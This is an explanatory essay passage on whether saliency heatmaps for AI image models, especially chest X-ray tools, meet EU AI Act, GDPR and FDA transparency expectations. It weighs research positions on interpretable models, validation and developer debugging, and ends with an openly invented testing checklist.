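Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as far as appropriate, to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard it. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example of what overseers might take into account, so a heatmap is one option among several. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. A plausible heatmap may undermine this awareness by making a wrong output more convincing. A provider could still arguably comply with a warning and some training, because the article requires awareness of over-reliance but no evidence that it is low.

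A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which matters for surveillance. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second person adds little protection if both rely on the same misleading heatmap.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other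 EU law already provides the same right.

A heatmap alone would not satisfy Article 86, because the right covers the whole decision and not just the model's output. Someone whom the police stop after a weapons alarm needs to know whether the officers relied on the alarm alone, and a heatmap highlighting a knife does not show that. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. On that reading, the heatmap's faithfulness to the model also matters, because people cannot effectively challenge a decision by disputing evidence the model never used.

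Patients may fall outside Article 86. A diagnostic X-ray product is normally high-risk as a medical device, under Annex I. Annex III does include emergency patient triage, but the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* are systems that prioritise patients without performing clinical assessment or diagnosis. Software that detects a collapsed lung therefore seems to fall outside Annex III, while a system that decides who is eligible for mammogram screening is covered. This boundary could still move. *AI Act*, a law firm's summary (Kowalski, 2026), reports that the Commission's guidelines on classification are a draft, with the final version due by the end of 2026. Content moderation is also outside Annex III. It falls under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give users reasons when removing their posts.

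The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices remain in the second group. The postponement covers only the chapter that contains these two articles and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in another chapter and, read literally, has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the classification rules it depends on do not apply yet, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

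If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit particular requirements where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. An X-ray product already in use could therefore keep an unexplained heatmap for years without breaching the Act, although medical device law would still apply.

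### What would have changed the result

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains an older right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It might be enough to explain how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result, but neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

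The case was about credit data, and the court did not consider images. If its reasoning is applied to images, an edited image is a better explanation than a heatmap. An edited image can show that an alarm stops when the person with the knife faces the other way, which tells the affected person what would have changed the result. A heatmap that colours the knife doesn't give them that information or describe a procedure or principle. The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" also comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests. This matters for heatmaps because a model's owner can manipulate them, and an outside body with access to the model could run its own tests.

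The GDPR right usually does not help a patient when a doctor makes the final decision, because the decision is then not fully automated. Article 86 does not require full automation. But according to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, its practical effect is likely to be limited, partly because the GDPR right takes precedence where both apply and partly because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

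### American guidance and two products

In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles define transparency as the clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The phrase "when available" allows for devices that cannot explain individual outputs. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommended that labelling describe a model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations. Neither document is binding. A heatmap would not replace any of this information, and it would also need explaining because it is one of the device's outputs.

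A heatmap on the X-ray would put some American products outside their legal category. The FDA's category for radiology triage software covers programs that alert staff to urgent cases but do not mark or highlight a location in the original image. One example is HealthPNX, which the FDA cleared in 2019 to prioritise chest X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung. According to its public clearance documents, it flags the whole case and is not intended to direct attention to specific parts of the image.

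OsteoDetect, which the FDA authorised in 2018, does mark the image. Its documents describe software that identifies and highlights fractures near the wrist. The highlight means "there may be a fracture here", which is a claim about the patient, so a radiologist's outline is the right standard for checking it. It is not a claim about which parts of the X-ray influenced the model, and a doctor who reads it that way is assuming more than the manufacturer has promised.

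### Four answers to the problem

The rules leave developers free to include heatmaps or not, and researchers disagree about whether they should.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would replace heatmaps with models that need no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation added afterwards cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, and users can't tell which. An interpretable model avoids this because its explanation is part of the calculation. For images, such a model might compare parts of an X-ray with parts of known cases and add up the similarities. If it matched a chest tube with other chest tubes, a radiologist could see that this comparison had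 contributed to the score.

Interpretable models don't exist for every task. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Rudin co-wrote, favors them where feasible but notes that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable version. Rudin's 2019 proposal allows for this, since it would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The proposal obliges manufacturers to look for such a model but doesn't tell a hospital what to do with the black box if they can't find one. A similarity score also leaves some guesswork about why two patches match, since they can be alike in shape, brightness or sharpness.

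*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues for relying on validation instead of heatmaps. It argues that a heatmap for one patient leaves the doctor to guess how the model used the highlighted area, and people tend to assume it used whatever they would have used. Thorough testing on many patients directly measures whether the model works. Doctors already prescribe paracetamol, for example, on the basis of trials, although its mechanism is not fully understood.

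However, validation can miss a shortcut that works in every hospital, as the chest tube may. Supporters of validation can reply that the remedy is to validate better, by reporting separate results for patients without tubes. They can add that heatmaps are a poor safeguard for individual patients, since doctors who saw heatmaps in the study by Jabbour and colleagues still lost about 9 points of accuracy when the model was biased. This reply is convincing for known subgroups, but somebody has to think of a subgroup before testing it, and seeing a tube highlighted on a heatmap is one way to get the idea.

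The argument for keeping heatmaps as a tool for developers is that developers can test them. A developer can take the highlighted area as a guess about what the model relies on, edit that part of the image and see whether the output changes, as researchers did with the source tag on the horse photographs. If the guess is wrong, the developer has wasted only a few runs of the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods, and 76.5% had found the methods at least moderately helpful. About 71% used feature attribution, the family of methods that includes heatmaps, and 53% wanted to debug models. Only 8.8% named regulatory compliance as a goal.

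The main objection, drawn from the same survey, is that many users skip the test. Nearly a quarter (23.5%) either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it, and 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. They chose methods more often because they were easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because of rigorous research (29.4%). People who like these methods may also have been more willing to answer. Defenders can reply that these are faults in how people use heatmaps, and that a team can make the editing test compulsory. That would help with visible cues such as tubes and tags, but not with blur or other differences across the whole image, where the heatmap may not suggest what to edit. Developers would still need tests that do not start from a heatmap.

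Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to settle what explanations are for before building more methods. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% formally defined a goal for explanations and 11% included a study with users. They checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88%. Even if about 12% of all the answers were wrong, most papers would still have proposed a new method. The 11% figures are less secure, since wrong answers alone could produce a number of that size.

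In one of their examples, a heatmap correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram that the radiologist has already found, but provides no information about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next. Whether the heatmap is complete enough depends on which of these the radiologist needed, so its purpose has to be defined first. They also accept that faithfulness may be unnecessary if a user only wants to know whether to rely on an output, but they usually consider it necessary, though not sufficient.

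Critics of this position can point to deep learning, where useful methods came before the theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in the rising accuracy of its predictions, while explanation research has no such measure. This is slightly overstated, because experiments with planted cues do show whether a heatmap finds the cue, and some methods do better than others. But these results have not carried over reliably from one kind of cue to another, and they do not measure whether heatmaps improve anyone's decisions. Moshkovitz and colleagues are also more moderate than their title suggests, since they do not call for a halt to new methods or deny that practitioners benefit from existing ones.

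### Who uses the map, and for what

Much of the dispute comes from imagining different users. The table sets out what each position assumes.

| Position | User of the heatmap | Decision | Error that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable models | Nobody, since the doctor sees the model's own comparisons | Whether to accept one result | An explanation that differs from the calculation |
| Validation | Developers and auditors, if anyone | Whether to use the model at all | Harm to patients that testing did not reveal |
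| Tool for developers | Developers | Which cue to test next | A shortcut that nobody tests |
| Foundations first | Whoever the method is designed for | A task fixed in advance | Depends on the task |

The acceptable error rate depends on who uses the heatmap. Suppose 20 of 100 heatmaps highlight something suspicious, but the model relied on the suspicious cue in only 5 of those 20, a false alarm rate of 75%. The heatmaps are still useful to a developer, who finds 5 genuine cases in 20 tests. They are harmful in the clinic if a radiologist rejects the output each time, because 15 results would be discarded for no good reason.

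A manufacturer could therefore combine these positions by searching for an interpretable model first, using heatmaps during development if it finds none, and validating the finished product on the patients most likely to reveal that the model relies on a shortcut. The remaining disagreement is over showing the heatmap to a doctor alongside an individual result. Ghassemi and colleagues oppose relying on it in that setting, and a manufacturer who wants to show it anyway needs evidence about that specific use.

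### A checklist for one chest X-ray product

The following example uses an invented product and invented results to show how a manufacturer could gather that evidence. The product is a model that scores emergency chest X-rays for collapsed lung, raises an alarm at 0.50 and displays an occlusion map.

1. Name the question. Here it is "which areas lower the score for collapsed lung when hidden?" The map does not answer "where is the air?" or "why a collapsed lung and not fluid?" The manufacturer also names the user, an emergency doctor who has to decide whether a radiologist should look at the X-ray immediately.

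2. List the context that should matter before anyone looks at a map. Radiologists might list the edge of the lung, the missing lung markings beyond it, a heart or windpipe pushed to one side, and whether the patient was lying down, which changes where the air collects. They would list the chest tube, the side marker and any text as cues that should not raise the score. Exposure belongs in a third group, as a legitimate correction that is not a sign of disease.

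3. Hide each region, then the combinations. With five regions there are 32 versions of each X-ray, few enough to run them all. For the lung edge and the tube, suppose that one patient's scores are those of the earlier chest-tube example:

| X-ray given to the model (invented figures) | Tube visible | Tube hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lung edge visible | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Lung edge hidden | 0.85 | 0.25 |

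Hiding the tube lowers the model's score by 0.60 and hiding the lung edge lowers it by 0.05, whether or not the other is visible. The model therefore does not rely more on the edge when the tube is missing. To test the effect of an arrangement, such as a displaced heart, the tester would edit the image to move the heart back to its normal position.

4. Compare with controls. An equally large patch over empty background lowers the score by only 0.02, and a convincing edit that removes the tube lowers it by 0.56, so the grey cover explains little of the effect. Across 200 treated patients, removing the tube cancels the alarm in 120, while a control edit of the same size cancels it in 4. The manufacturer also compares patients whose collapses are of similar size and finds that the model detects 96% of those with a tube and 62% of those without. Finally, it checks that the heatmaps locate the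 lung edge or tube better than one fixed map used for every patient, and that they change when the network's weights are randomised.

This product fails at the fourth step. A warning would not fix this, because most patients who arrive with a new collapse have no tube. The manufacturer has to retrain the model and repeat the tests. Suppose that after retraining, hiding the tube lowers the score by 0.03 and hiding the lung edge lowers it by 0.55, and that the model detects 93% of collapses in patients with a tube and 88% in patients without one.

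5. Test with readers. Emergency doctors all see the X-ray and the score, and a randomly chosen half also see the heatmap. The manufacturer reports separately how often they accept right and wrong outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the acceptance of wrong outputs, it needs about 385 readings of wrong outputs in each group, and more if each doctor contributes many of them. A model that is right 95% of the time would produce that many only in about 7,700 ordinary readings per group, so the test set needs extra errors. Manufacturers seem to have few examples to follow: Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a roughly edited review of 24 studies, report that experts had not evaluated most of the heatmaps.

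6. State the limits beside the map, where the doctor will see them. If the reader test finds no rise in accepted errors, the text could be: "Colour shows where hiding part of the image lowers the score for collapsed lung. It does not outline the collapse, and areas without colour may also have affected the score. In patients without a chest tube, the model misses about 12 collapses in 100. We have not tested it on patients lying down."
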